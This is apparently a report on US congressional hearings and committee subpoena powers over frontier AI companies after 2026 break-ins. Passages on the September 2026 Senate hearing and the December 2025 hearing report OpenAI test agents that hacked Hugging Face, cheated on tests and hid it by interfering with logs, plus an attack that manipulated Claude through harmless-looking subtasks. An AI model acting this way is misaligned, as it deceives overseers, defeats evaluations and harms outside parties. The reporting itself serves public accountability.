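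The committee may have lost nothing by hearing from Graham instead of Amodei, since Graham probably knew more about how attackers could misuse Claude. But a specialist can honestly say that a question belongs to another department, as both men did when members asked about immigration, and usually can't commit the company to anything. Graham should satisfy a committee that wants to know how an attack worked, but to learn why the company released a model despite a warning, it needs someone who took part in the decision.

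A private meeting can replace a hearing. In the week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, invited Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang to his office. Warner's spokesperson would not give the agenda (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*, 2026). On 29 July Altman met other senators from both parties, including Bernie Moreno and Raphael Warnock. Altman said they had discussed the hack "a little bit", but the meetings were mainly about OpenAI's next models (The American Bazaar, *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident*, 2026).

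Altman also said publicly during the visit that he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). The visit gave OpenAI a day of access and a favourable headline eight days after it admitted that its models had hacked another company. Five days after the visit, Ogles and Delia Ramirez announced that they had asked OpenAI for a briefing.

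Private meetings are useful to senators too. They can ask basic questions without embarrassment, and a company may share details that would help attackers if made public. But there is normally no transcript, so nobody can compare what Altman told Moreno with what he told Warnock. When Hawley said Altman had declined to testify in September, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties. OpenAI could fairly cite these meetings as evidence of cooperation, but they gave the public no answers.

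Committees sometimes choose an informal format. A House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with executives, academics and companies that use AI. According to an account on Rep. Min's website, members raised sexual deepfakes, AI systems that might refuse military orders, the war with Iran and the climate. A discussion this broad can educate members, but it is a poor way to find out what happened at one company.

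### The hearings from 2023 to 2025

The executives at the main congressional hearings on frontier AI appear to have come by invitation, without a subpoena.

| Date | Committee | Witness from a frontier AI developer | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Rules for AI |
| 25 July 2023 | The same subcommittee | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Regulation and severe risks |
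| 17 September 2024 | The same subcommittee | None; former insiders testified | Safety practices inside the companies |
| 8 May 2025 | Senate Commerce Committee | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Competition with China |
| 17 December 2025 | Two House Homeland Security subcommittees | Logan Graham, Anthropic; Royal Hansen, Google | AI-assisted espionage |
| 14 January 2026 | House Education and Workforce Committee | Chaya Nayak, OpenAI | Jobs and skills |
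| Early June 2026 | House Homeland Security subcommittee on cybersecurity | Sandra Joyce, Google | AI and critical infrastructure |
| 30 September 2026 | Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management | None; Altman declined | Attacks by AI agents |
| 1 December 2026 | House Science subcommittee on research | None | Benefits of AI |

Altman's first appearance, in May 2023, was friendly. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, opened the hearing with a recording of an AI clone of his voice. Altman testified under oath beside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry. He proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. He also wanted developers to test models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping onto the internet. When asked about a pause in development,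 Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months.

Amodei told the same subcommittee in July that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks. That September, Blumenthal and Hawley, then the subcommittee's ranking member, published a plan for a licensing body much like the one Altman had described. The hearings gave the two senators ideas and made their plan somewhat easier to defend politically, but the plan lacked enough support to pass, and Congress has not created the body.

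In September 2024, the subcommittee instead called former insiders from AI companies. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, testified that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have exploited security weaknesses to steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and former employees of Google and Meta also testified. No serving executive would have volunteered Saunders's claim, but former insiders' knowledge goes out of date, and they cannot produce the company's records. The witnesses asked for better protection for whistleblowers, and Hawley co-sponsored a bill to provide it, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the following May.

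When Altman returned in May 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee wanted to know how America could stay ahead of China. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, described his audience as "largely friendly and deferential lawmakers". In 2023 Altman had suggested requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models, but he now said such a requirement would be "disastrous". Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chair, used the hearing to announce a bill that would let AI companies seek waivers from federal rules, and he introduced it four months later.

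The December 2025 hearing was the closest precedent for an inquiry into a specific incident. Anthropic had reported that the Chinese group attacked about 30 targets and used Claude for 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. A handful of the attacks succeeded. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, asked Graham why Anthropic had taken about two weeks to notice. The answer, recorded in Rev's transcript *Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, was that the attackers had hidden where their traffic came from, split the operation into tasks that looked harmless on their own, and convinced Claude that it was doing legitimate security work.

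Magaziner replied that a request to find somebody's weaknesses should raise an alarm immediately. That was a reasonable thought from a layperson, but defenders make the same requests, as Graham had started to explain. Magaziner then spent his remaining time asking all four witnesses what regulation was needed. Hansen described Google's voluntary security framework, which did not answer the question, and the five minutes ran out.

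Other members raised other subjects. Shri Thanedar, the ranking member of one subcommittee, spent much of his time on immigration and Nvidia chip sales to China. Graham had asked for government testing of models and better channels for sharing information about attacks. When the cybersecurity subcommittee returned to AI in June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic sent no witnesses of their own. The witnesses were a start-up founder, a digital rights advocate, Google's Sandra Joyce and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI and Anthropic helped to found (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

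### Who has testified about the 2026 break-ins

By early December 2026, no committee appears to have heard public testimony from OpenAI or Anthropic about the break-ins. OpenAI had testified in the House in January, six months before the Hugging Face incident. *Testimony of Chaya Nayak* (Nayak, 2026) describes the company's work on training and certificates for workers.

Hawley's hearing on 30 September came closest. Altman was absent, and Hawley swore in five outside witnesses, including Chris Painter, president of METR, which had investigated the incident with OpenAI's permission. Painter testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test, and that those on the unauthorised message board had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. He said the agents found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs (Liu, 2026,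 *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of that effort.

Painter's sworn testimony was valuable because it corrected the impression that the agents had simply strayed in search of answers. But METR had seen only what OpenAI allowed it to see, so Painter could describe the agents' behaviour in detail but could say much less about when OpenAI's leaders understood it or why they resumed testing. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's ranking member, raised the wider problem that policymakers do not know how many such incidents companies never report.

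The other witnesses mostly discussed what to do next. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wanted independent evaluations throughout a model's development. Senator Ruben Gallego asked him how far away AI systems were from communicating in ways people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered, explaining that researchers had seen partly unintelligible reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before.

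Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, warned that criminal hacking laws usually require proof of intent, which is hard to apply to an autonomous agent. Ohm's testimony supported a bill Hawley had announced the day before, which would make companies liable for reckless design. Several of Hawley's fellow Republicans were more worried about falling behind China. The hearing could not establish whether OpenAI had been reckless.

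No witness from OpenAI or Anthropic appeared at the next sessions either. On 1 December, at a hearing titled "Innovation at Work", a House subcommittee heard from a biotechnology executive, a veterans' accessibility advocate, the founder of a space biology company and the mathematician Terence Tao (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing*, 2026). Huang gave two House committees a closed-door interview the same day (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but his company, Nvidia, makes chips and was not responsible for the break-ins.

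### The companies in New York

Five days after Altman's absence from the Senate, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta appeared before the New York City Council. Council members asked an OpenAI executive to quantify the risk of a catastrophic AI failure. She could not, and the council's speaker called her answer "flippant", according to 650 KENI's *AI Leaders Struggle To Address Safety Risks* (2026), a brief AI-assisted summary from a radio station. The companies would not guarantee that their systems would always obey safeguards or promise to accept legal responsibility for harm.

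The New York City Council got AI companies to appear when a Senate subcommittee could not, and one likely reason is that it did not need a chief executive to come. Companies can send a policy executive to a city hearing at little risk, whereas Hawley wanted Altman, whose appearance would have been national news. The council also introduced 10 AI bills, and a company that stays away has less chance to shape them. New York's charter also lets the council subpoena witnesses, although it is unclear whether that affected anyone's decision.

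The companies' presence added little new information about the break-ins. No honest witness could have given a precise probability of catastrophe, so the "flippant" exchange is weak evidence of evasion. The answer on liability was more useful. Hawley had spent much of his hearing asking academics and researchers who should pay when an AI agent causes damage, and in New York the companies themselves declined to say that they would.

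### Theatre or a record

Critics often dismiss hearings as theatre, and there is good evidence that members perform. Ju Yeon Park's *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021) analysed nearly 13,000 transcripts of House committee hearings from 1997 to 2016. People rated a sample of members' statements on how much they sent a political message instead of seeking information, and Park trained a model on those ratings to score the rest. Grandstanding was more common among minority-party members when one party controlled the presidency and both chambers. Democrats were in that position in December 2025, when Thanedar turned to immigration. Park argues that members with little power over legislation use hearings to reach an audience instead.

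Even hearings held for show can have effects. *Investigating the President* (2014), by Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler, combined data on more than 3,500 investigative hearings with over fifty years of polling. Twenty extra days of hearings in a month were associated with a fall of about 2.5 percentage points in the president's approval rating. Committees may investigate more when a president is already in trouble, so the correlation alone proves little. But in a survey experiment, also reported in the book, accusations of misconduct did more damage when they came from Congress than when the same accusations came from elsewhere. The research covered presidents rather than technology companies, and it did not measure whether anyone's conduct improved. Still, it suggests why OpenAI's Sam Altman might prefer private meetings to a public hearing.

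Committees also use hearings to gather information. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), by Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You, covers more than 74,000 hearings and about 755,000 witnesses between 1960 and 2018. The amount of analytical information in testimony varied with the kind of witness, and partisan considerations affected whom committees called. By choosing the witnesses, the chair therefore decides much of what a hearing can reveal. In September, a panel of researchers gave Hawley a clear technical account of the agents' behaviour but told him almost nothing about OpenAI's management.

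The better defence of hearings is that they put a company's position on the public record. Altman's 2023 testimony is still useful because anyone can compare it with his 2025 testimony or with the escape of OpenAI's models in 2026. Other companies and investigators can likewise check Graham's explanation of the two-week delay. This defence holds only when the right person attends and a member asks a question precise enough that the answer is worth checking later.

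House committees can relax the five-minute limit on each member's questions. Their rules allow chosen members or committee staff to question a witness for up to an hour in total, split equally between the parties. An executive can fairly easily fill one member's five minutes with talk, but would find that much harder with a committee lawyer who had half an hour and Casar's 23 questions.

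## How House and Senate committees authorise a subpoena

Sam Altman could stay away from Josh Hawley's hearing in September 2026 because nobody had subpoenaed him. Subpoenaing a witness takes three steps (Congressional Research Service, 2018). A committee first authorises the subpoena by approving it under its rules. The chair or another member then issues it by signing it and giving it to someone, who serves it by delivering it to the witness or company.

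A committee can authorise a subpoena without issuing it. A chair might announce that members have approved a subpoena for a chief executive, then leave it unsigned while the company's lawyers negotiate. The company may therefore not have received a subpoena even when a committee's "vote to subpoena" it has been reported in a headline.

Members mostly fight over authorising a subpoena, because signing and delivering it are nearly clerical. Each chamber's rules grant the power to subpoena, and each committee's own rules determine who can use it. The Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026) collects the committee rules for the current Congress. Committees adopt their rules again each Congress, so some may change in 2027.

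### House chairs can usually act alone

Clause 2(m) of House Rule XI lets any committee or subcommittee demand testimony and documents. Unless the committee has arranged otherwise, its members must vote to do so, with a majority present. On a committee of 45, at least 23 members must be present, and as few as 12 can approve the demand.

The vote takes place at a markup, the kind of meeting where a committee amends bills, and members can try to amend a subpoena in the same way. If a chair proposed a subpoena for OpenAI's test records, another member could move to shorten the period it covered or to demand the same records from Google.

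Most House chairs can authorise subpoenas without a committee vote, because the same clause lets a committee delegate the decision to its chair. Of the 22 House committees in the survey, 17 have given their chairs standing permission to do so. The exceptions are Appropriations, Armed Services, Ethics, Veterans' Affairs and Rules. The Rules chair has the power only during a kind of long adjournment that the House no longer takes. A committee that has delegated the power can still vote for a subpoena itself, so minority members can propose one.

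The chairs of the Oversight, Energy and Commerce, Homeland Security, and Science committees can subpoena a company without the ranking member's consent. The Oversight chair does not have to tell the ranking member beforehand. The Energy and Commerce chair must notify the ranking member first and, where practicable, consult them at least 72 hours ahead. Homeland Security and Science have similar rules, but with 24 hours instead of 72. Where notice is required, the minority has time to complain or suggest changes, but it cannot block the subpoena.

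The House Judiciary chair must show the ranking member a draft subpoena at least one calendar day in advance, including any list of documents the committee wants. The rule lets the chair skip this step in an emergency, such as when a voluntary witness refuses to answer a question. An AI executive who accepted the committee's invitation and then declined to discuss a model's test results could, in principle, receive a subpoena the same day.

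The power goes to the chair of the full committee, but Andy Ogles chairs only a subcommittee of House Homeland Security. If OpenAI had refused the briefing that he and Delia Ramirez requested in July for the Hugging Face inquiry, Ogles would have needed either authorisation from the full committee's chair or a majority vote in his subcommittee to issue a subpoena.

Under another House Homeland Security rule, the chair can add terms to a subpoena that stop the recipient and its lawyers from revealing the committee's inquiry, if the ranking member or the committee agrees. The committee must consider secrecy necessary for the investigation or for the security of information. The rule could apply in an AI case, and a demand for details of unfixed software flaws would be an obvious example.

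A chair's delegated subpoena power also depends on the committee having adopted its rules. At the start of the current Congress, the House passed a separate order letting the Judiciary chair subpoena former attorney general Merrick Garland before the committee had adopted its rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*.

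### Senate chairs usually need agreement or a vote

Paragraph 1 of Senate Rule XXVI authorises committees and subcommittees to subpoena witnesses and documents, but it does not specify a procedure. Most committees, including Judiciary, Banking and Finance, require the chair to get the ranking member's agreement. If the ranking member refuses, the committee can vote on the subpoena.

Some committees treat the ranking member's silence as agreement. On the Senate Commerce Committee, the chair can issue a subpoena if the ranking member has not objected within 72 hours of being notified, not counting weekends. This prevents a ranking member from blocking a subpoena by ignoring it.

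The majority party has more seats on the committee, so it should win if its members vote together. But it may need some minority members to attend. *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), a client note from the law firm Covington, explains that the Senate Commerce Committee needed at least one minority member present for a valid vote on a subpoena. The minority could therefore block a subpoena by staying away.

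Covington was describing rules from the previous Congress, because Commerce had not yet adopted new ones in June 2025. The Commerce subpoena rule in the Congressional Research Service's 2026 survey has the same approval requirement and refers to the same quorum provision, which sets how many members must attend, so the minority can probably still use this tactic. Senate Judiciary has a similar weakness, because nine members, including at least two from the minority, must be present for it to transact business, according to the Congressional Record's *U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary Rules of Procedure* (2025).

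Senators who boycotted a subpoena vote after a public failure like the Hugging Face break-in would look as if they were protecting OpenAI. They could defend a boycott more easily if the subpoena were plainly too broad, or if the chair had singled out a company for partisan reasons.

In early 2025 Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of Senate Commerce, sought the power to issue subpoenas alone. Covington thought disagreement over this had probably delayed the committee's new rules. The 2026 survey still lists the requirement for the ranking member's approval, so Cruz appears to have failed. Some fellow Republicans had doubts, with good reason, because any power they gave Cruz would pass to a Democratic chair once Republicans lost the Senate, as they now have.

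Bloomberg Law reported in February 2025 that the chair of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee had recently gained the power to issue subpoenas alone. The chair must give the ranking member written notice and normally wait 72 hours, not counting weekends. The ranking member can waive the wait, and the chair can cut it short by certifying in writing that the subpoena is urgent.

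The chair of that committee's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations can also authorise and issue a subpoena alone, with notice to the ranking member. The leaders of the full committee must also receive notice, normally 48 hours ahead and again not counting weekends, but they cannot veto the subpoena. Descriptions of the subcommittee differ on whether its chair can act alone, but its current rules, adopted on 20 February 2025 and printed in the Congressional Record (2025), allow it.

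The subcommittee's minority has power over steps other than issuing a subpoena. The chair can begin a preliminary inquiry alone but needs the ranking member's approval for an investigation. If all the minority members object to a public hearing, the subcommittee cannot hold it unless the full committee votes to allow it. The chair could therefore find it easier to get a company's documents than to question its chief executive in public.

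A company's lobbyists would generally prefer the usual Senate rule to the House one. In the Senate they can try to persuade the ranking member to object, whereas in most House committees the chair decides alone. The Senate rule also helps investigators, because a company will find it harder to dismiss a subpoena as a partisan stunt if the committee's leaders from both parties have approved it.

### Depositions

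A House committee chair can order a deposition, which is private testimony under oath, and issue a subpoena for it. When the House adopted its rules in January 2025, it gave this power to the chairs of the Intelligence Committee and every standing committee except Rules. A chair must consult the ranking member first but does not need their agreement.

According to Covington, the two parties take turns questioning the witness, in rounds of up to 60 minutes a side. The witness can refuse to answer a question only to preserve a privilege, a legal protection for certain confidential information. The chair decides whether to accept a claim of privilege. The witness cannot appeal against the decision, but a committee member can ask the full committee to reverse it.

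The House's standing rules give the Oversight Committee separate deposition authority. Its chair can subpoena a company's documents without notice but must consult the ranking member three days before a deposition, normally not counting weekends. The committee lets a witness bring two personal lawyers and bars most other outsiders from the room, so OpenAI might be unable to send its own lawyer when one of its engineers testifies. The House Education and Workforce Committee does admit a lawyer for the employer if the questions are likely to cover the witness's work.

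Senate committees can take depositions only if the Senate has authorised them to. Without that authority, a committee can subpoena a witness only to a hearing. When the Senate Judiciary Committee takes a deposition, both parties' staff take part on equal terms, and at least one senator must stay throughout unless the chair and ranking member waive the requirement. The committee's usual subpoena rule applies, so its chair cannot compel a deposition alone.

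### The committees most likely to question AI developers

The House and Senate set most of their committees' jurisdictions long before frontier AI existed, so committees claim jurisdiction over AI through older subjects. The House's *Rules of the Committee on Energy and Commerce*, for example, list interstate communications alongside public health, nuclear energy and tourism.

| Committee | Main claim on AI | Who authorises a subpoena | Can the minority block it? |
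|---|---|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce | Commerce, communications and consumer protection | The chair, after notifying the ranking member | No |
| House Science, Space, and Technology | Research and technical standards | The chair, after notifying the ranking member | No |
| House Oversight and Government Reform | Any matter | The chair, with no notice required | No |
| House Judiciary | Competition, copyright and criminal law | The chair, after consulting the ranking member | No |
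| House Homeland Security | Cybersecurity and infrastructure | The chair, after notifying the ranking member | No |
| House select committee on China | Technological competition with China | The chair, with no notice required | No |
| Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Commerce, communications and technology | The chair, if the ranking member approves or stays silent for 72 hours; otherwise a committee vote | Probably, by staying away from the vote |
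| Senate Judiciary | Privacy, competition and criminal law | The chair, if the ranking member agrees; otherwise a committee vote | On paper, by staying away from the vote |
| Senate Banking | Export controls and AI in finance | The chair, if the ranking member agrees; otherwise a committee vote | It can force a vote, which a united majority should win |
| Senate Intelligence | Foreign threats and intelligence agencies' use of AI | A committee vote | It has no veto, and a united majority should win the vote |
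| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Cybersecurity and the government's use of AI | The chair, normally after 72 hours' notice | No |
| Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations | A broad investigative remit | The chair, normally after 48 hours' notice | No, but it can obstruct an investigation or public hearing |

Every House committee in the table lets its chair decide whether to issue a subpoena, although the committees differ widely in what they cover. A House chair who wants to question OpenAI therefore mainly needs a plausible claim to jurisdiction over the subject and a willingness to issue a subpoena. Senate committee rules vary much more, and Commerce, perhaps the most natural committee for an AI inquiry, is among the hardest places to get a contested subpoena.

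The Senate Intelligence Committee is unusual in letting either its chair or its vice chair, the senior minority member, sign a subpoena the committee has authorised. A reluctant chair therefore cannot stop an authorised subpoena by leaving it unsigned, but the minority still needs enough votes to authorise it.

The Congressional Research Service notes that comprehensive figures on how often committees use these powers are not readily available. Neither chamber requires a committee to publish its subpoenas, so a committee could have subpoenaed an AI company this year without announcing it.

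### One subpoena in two chambers

Suppose a chair wants a developer's internal safety test results and the ranking member objects. In either chamber, committee staff would begin by drafting the subpoena. A demand for "safety test results" would be too vague, because the company could send a page of summary scores. Careful drafters would name the models and dates, and ask separately for final reports, raw logs and employees' messages about the findings. They would also set a deadline and a place for delivery. Lawyers from the House Office of General Counsel or the Senate Office of Legal Counsel could advise on whether the draft was legally sound.

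The chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee must give 72 hours' notice before signing a subpoena. During that time, the ranking member may object, for example that the demand is too broad and would expose trade secrets, but the chair can either narrow the draft or ignore the objection. After the chair signs, staff serve the subpoena on the company, and the chair has a week to tell the rest of the committee. The House Oversight chair can sign a subpoena without the 72-hour wait.

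At Senate Commerce, the same objection on Tuesday means the chair must call a meeting instead of acting alone. The ranking member might propose limiting the subpoena to final reports, which the company would much rather hand over than its staff's messages. A couple of majority senators might prefer that too. The original version passes if the whole majority votes for it and at least one minority senator attends, but it probably fails if the whole minority stays away.

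The Senate Judiciary Committee could take even longer. The chair must normally give three calendar days' notice of a meeting, and any member can then postpone an item for at least a week. If senators want to keep debating, ending the debate takes twelve votes, including one from the minority. In theory, a united minority could therefore hold up the subpoena indefinitely, even if its members attended every meeting.

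If the chair of Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs gave notice on the same Monday, the chair could sign the subpoena on Thursday despite the objection, almost exactly as at House Energy and Commerce. Senators who expect resistance therefore have a reason to steer an AI inquiry towards the Homeland Security committee. They would need to present the company's testing as a matter of cybersecurity or government operations, which is fairly easy after a break-in but harder for a general inquiry into whether a model is safe.

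In all these cases, if the company still refused to comply after receiving the subpoena, the full House or Senate would have to vote before the committee could enforce it.

### Could Hawley have subpoenaed OpenAI?

Hawley chairs the subcommittee on disaster management, which has its own subpoena power. He could have subpoenaed OpenAI as chair, but he could not have done it alone if the ranking member, Andy Kim, had objected. Stanciuc described Hawley as having "subpoena-adjacent machinery", which understates his power.

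The full committee lets its subcommittees write their own subpoena rules, and Hawley's subcommittee chose stricter rules than the full committee's. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rules of Procedure for the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management* (2025) require the chair, Hawley, to get approval from the ranking member, Kim. If Kim had not responded within two weekdays, Hawley could have issued a subpoena without that approval. If Kim had objected, Hawley would have needed a subcommittee vote with at least one Democrat present.

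Hawley would then have had to notify the chair and ranking member of the full committee and wait another two weekdays. Neither could have vetoed the subpoena, and Hawley could have skipped the wait by certifying that it was urgent. Even without any shortcut, and if Kim had stayed silent, the process would have taken only about four weekdays.

Hawley had time for this process between opening his investigation on 10 September and holding his hearing on 30 September, but he did not invite Altman until the Friday before the hearing. If Kim had approved a subpoena that day, the normal notice period for the full committee's leaders would still have run until Tuesday, the day before the hearing. Hawley could have certified that the matter was urgent, but Altman's lawyers could then easily have complained about the lack of warning.

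There is no public sign that Hawley asked Kim to approve a subpoena, or that Kim would have refused. Kim complained at the hearing about unreported incidents, which suggests some sympathy for getting the records. Hawley had also given OpenAI until 1 October, the day after the hearing, to produce documents, so a subpoena for them in September would have come before his own deadline. The most likely explanation is that he chose not to seek a subpoena.

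The subcommittee's rule would have limited a subpoena from Hawley, because it covers witnesses and documents "at a hearing" and does not mention depositions, whereas the full committee's rule mentions both. The full committee's rules apply to the subcommittee "where applicable", so Hawley might have argued that he could require a private deposition. But a subpoena for Altman to appear at a public hearing, with OpenAI's documents due the same day, would have been easier to defend.

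Hawley had less power in his 2025 inquiry into chatbots and children, which he ran from the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, according to his office. Judiciary's rule gives the subpoena power to the full committee's chair, Chuck Grassley, even when the witness is due to appear before a subcommittee. To subpoena Meta, Hawley would have needed either Grassley to act with the ranking member's agreement or a vote of the whole committee. This may help explain why he later investigated OpenAI through a subcommittee on disaster management, where he needed only for Kim to approve or not object.

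## Why a party leader or single member cannot compel testimony

No rule in the Congressional Research Service's survey lets the Speaker, the majority leader or the minority leader issue subpoenas. Speaker Mike Johnson could not have subpoenaed AI chief executives himself, and several committee chairs could have done it without him. Stanciuc's August 2026 headline, that only Johnson could put them under oath, is legally wrong on both counts.

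If the whole House votes to summon a witness, House Rule I requires the Speaker to sign the subpoena, but its authority comes from the vote. Without a vote, OpenAI could treat a "subpoena" from Speaker Johnson as a letter of inquiry. The House now leaves nearly all subpoenas to its committees.

Stanciuc's article was more careful than its headline, because it said that scheduling belonged to Johnson "and to Republican committee chairs".

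### What the Speaker can do

Johnson can best influence the committees through the choice of their chairs. House Republicans choose most of their chairs through a steering committee, on which the Speaker has more votes than anyone else, and the party's members then confirm the choices. The Speaker has more freedom in choosing the chair of the Intelligence Committee. In January 2025 Johnson removed its chair, Mike Turner, and replaced him with Rick Crawford.

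Few chairs are as vulnerable to the Speaker as Turner was, but most want something from the Speaker, such as floor time for a bill or another term as chair. A private request from the Speaker to call Sam Altman, or not to call him, would therefore carry weight. The pressure is weaker on a chair who is about to leave the job, and Republican rules normally limit chairs to three terms.

The Speaker, who controls the floor, can also bring up a resolution that directs a committee to investigate a subject or gives its chair a power that the committee's rules do not. In September 2025 the House adopted such a resolution, with its leaders' support, directing the Oversight Committee to continue investigating the government's handling of the Jeffrey Epstein case. A similar resolution on AI would need only a simple majority and could put one committee in charge of questions that several now claim.

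The most powerful option is a select committee, a temporary committee that the House creates for a particular subject. A House resolution sets the committee's task, size and powers, and the Speaker then appoints its members. The Congressional Research Service explains that the House's ordinary subpoena rule applies to a select committee unless the House decides otherwise. The House created the January 6 Committee this way on 30 June 2021, by 222 votes to 190. Speaker Nancy Pelosi could not sign the committee's subpoenas, but she shaped its membership by rejecting two of the five members whom the Republican leader had proposed.

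However, a select committee needs the House's approval and takes time to set up. The January 6 Committee issued its first subpoenas on 23 September, nearly three months after the vote. Party leaders can set up a weaker body on their own. In February 2024 Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, announced a 24-member task force on AI. It published a long report that December, but it was not a committee and could not subpoena anyone.

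Johnson evidently had access to AI executives, but after the August letter he used none of these powers to bring them in and showed no sign of wanting them under oath. On 29 September 2026 he had lunch at the White House with President Trump and a group that included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Afterwards he promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel", praised the industry's own statement of principles and committed to no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The next day, Altman did not attend Josh Hawley's Senate hearing.

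Earlier that month, a group of House Democrats had asked Johnson to delay a recess that would last until early November so that the House could pass AI safeguards first, CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. The recess ruled out floor votes but not hearings, since House committees can meet while the House is away. However, few members want to attend a hearing in Washington a month before an election.

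The headline is about half right in practice. A chair who subpoenaed Altman in September would have gone against the evident mood of both the Speaker and the president, and no House chair seems to have tried. If Johnson had publicly asked for the hearing, he would probably have got it. But the word "only" is wrong, because seventeen House chairs could have issued a subpoena without his permission, and he has no authority over the Senate, where Hawley held the one hearing that came close to what Casar wanted.

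### What the Senate majority leader can do

John Thune, the Republican majority leader, has less influence over chairs than Johnson does. The Republicans on each Senate committee choose their chair, usually by seniority, and the party's other senators confirm the choice. Thune can propose a select committee on AI, but it would normally need sixty votes to overcome opponents' delays, and therefore support from both parties. In February 1973 the Senate voted 77–0 to create the select committee that investigated the Watergate scandal.

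The leader matters more for legislation than for testimony. In September 2026, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley could start an investigation and hold a hearing without Thune's help, but he needed the leaders to get his bill to the floor. Roll Call reported that Thune was meanwhile working with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a different bill about catastrophic risks.

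A majority leader can also attract witnesses by inviting them. On 13 September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held a closed forum on AI with Altman, Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. More than 60 senators attended, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023). No congressional hearing on frontier AI has brought together a comparable group of executives.

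Schumer and three colleagues formed the Senate AI Working Group. It wanted its forums to complement the work of committees because AI did not fit within any one committee's jurisdiction, which is a reasonable argument for an educational session. But nobody testified under oath, and the public could not watch. Hawley objected to the closed doors and refused to attend. The executives could attend partly because they risked little, so their attendance is weak evidence that they would have come to be questioned about a break-in.

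Minority leaders have less power because they do not control a committee or the floor. They can recommend members for a select committee and help their party's ranking members coordinate.

### Moving a subpoena from the minority

Minority members cannot issue a subpoena, as Stanciuc wrote, but they can propose one at a suitable committee meeting, and the committee can approve it even if the chair opposes it.

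In the House, a member can even request a subpoena during a hearing. House Rule XI requires the chair to receive requests to subpoena additional witnesses, and requires the committee to "dispose of" them. The majority usually responds by moving to table the request, which in Congress means rejecting it without debate. The minority loses if the majority's members are in the room and vote together, but hearings are often half empty because members come and go between other meetings.

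Gerry Connolly, then the senior Democrat on House Oversight, took advantage of this on 5 February 2025. Elon Musk was running the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's effort to cut the federal workforce. At a hearing on the size of government, Connolly asked the committee to subpoena Musk, according to House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Connolly Motions to Subpoena Elon Musk* (2025). MeriTalk reported that the request seemed to surprise the Republicans, who hurried into the room.

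News reports usually give the result as a 19–20 defeat for the subpoena, but the members seem to have voted on whether to table it. Raw Story's *'Care to explain?' Silicon Valley Democrat called out for missing vote* describes the Republican Virginia Foxx moving to table it after the chair, James Comer, refused to allow debate. That fits the account in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats zero in on Musk with subpoena attempt*, in which Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who missed the vote, complained that the committee had called a procedural vote "without notice".

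Some Democrats blamed Khanna for the defeat, which was only partly fair. His vote would have defeated the motion to table by tying it at 20–20. But the subpoena itself would then have needed a majority, so another tie would have defeated the subpoena too. The committee has seats for 26 Republicans and 21 Democrats, and more Republicans were probably on their way.

The Democrats tried again on 5 June, at a hearing about the federal government's use of AI. Connolly had died in May, and Stephen Lynch was temporarily the senior Democrat. Lynch moved to subpoena Musk, and the Republican Nancy Mace held a voice vote and declared that the noes had won. Democrats objected, and Mace suspended the hearing until enough Republicans had arrived for a recorded vote, according to MeriTalk. The Republicans then tabled the motion 21–20, as reported in Axios' *GOP blocks Democrats' latest effort to subpoena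 Musk* (2025). Khanna was present this time. A presiding member who can pause a hearing until absent colleagues arrive can remove most of the advantage of a surprise motion.

### The Epstein motion

On 23 July 2025, the minority won a subpoena vote at a hearing of House Oversight's subcommittee on federal law enforcement. The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Summer Lee of Pennsylvania, moved to subpoena the Justice Department for its files on Epstein. *House Dems dare GOP on Epstein files* (Groves and Brown, 2025) reports that the chair, Clay Higgins, postponed the vote. He held it later that day, and the motion passed 8–2.

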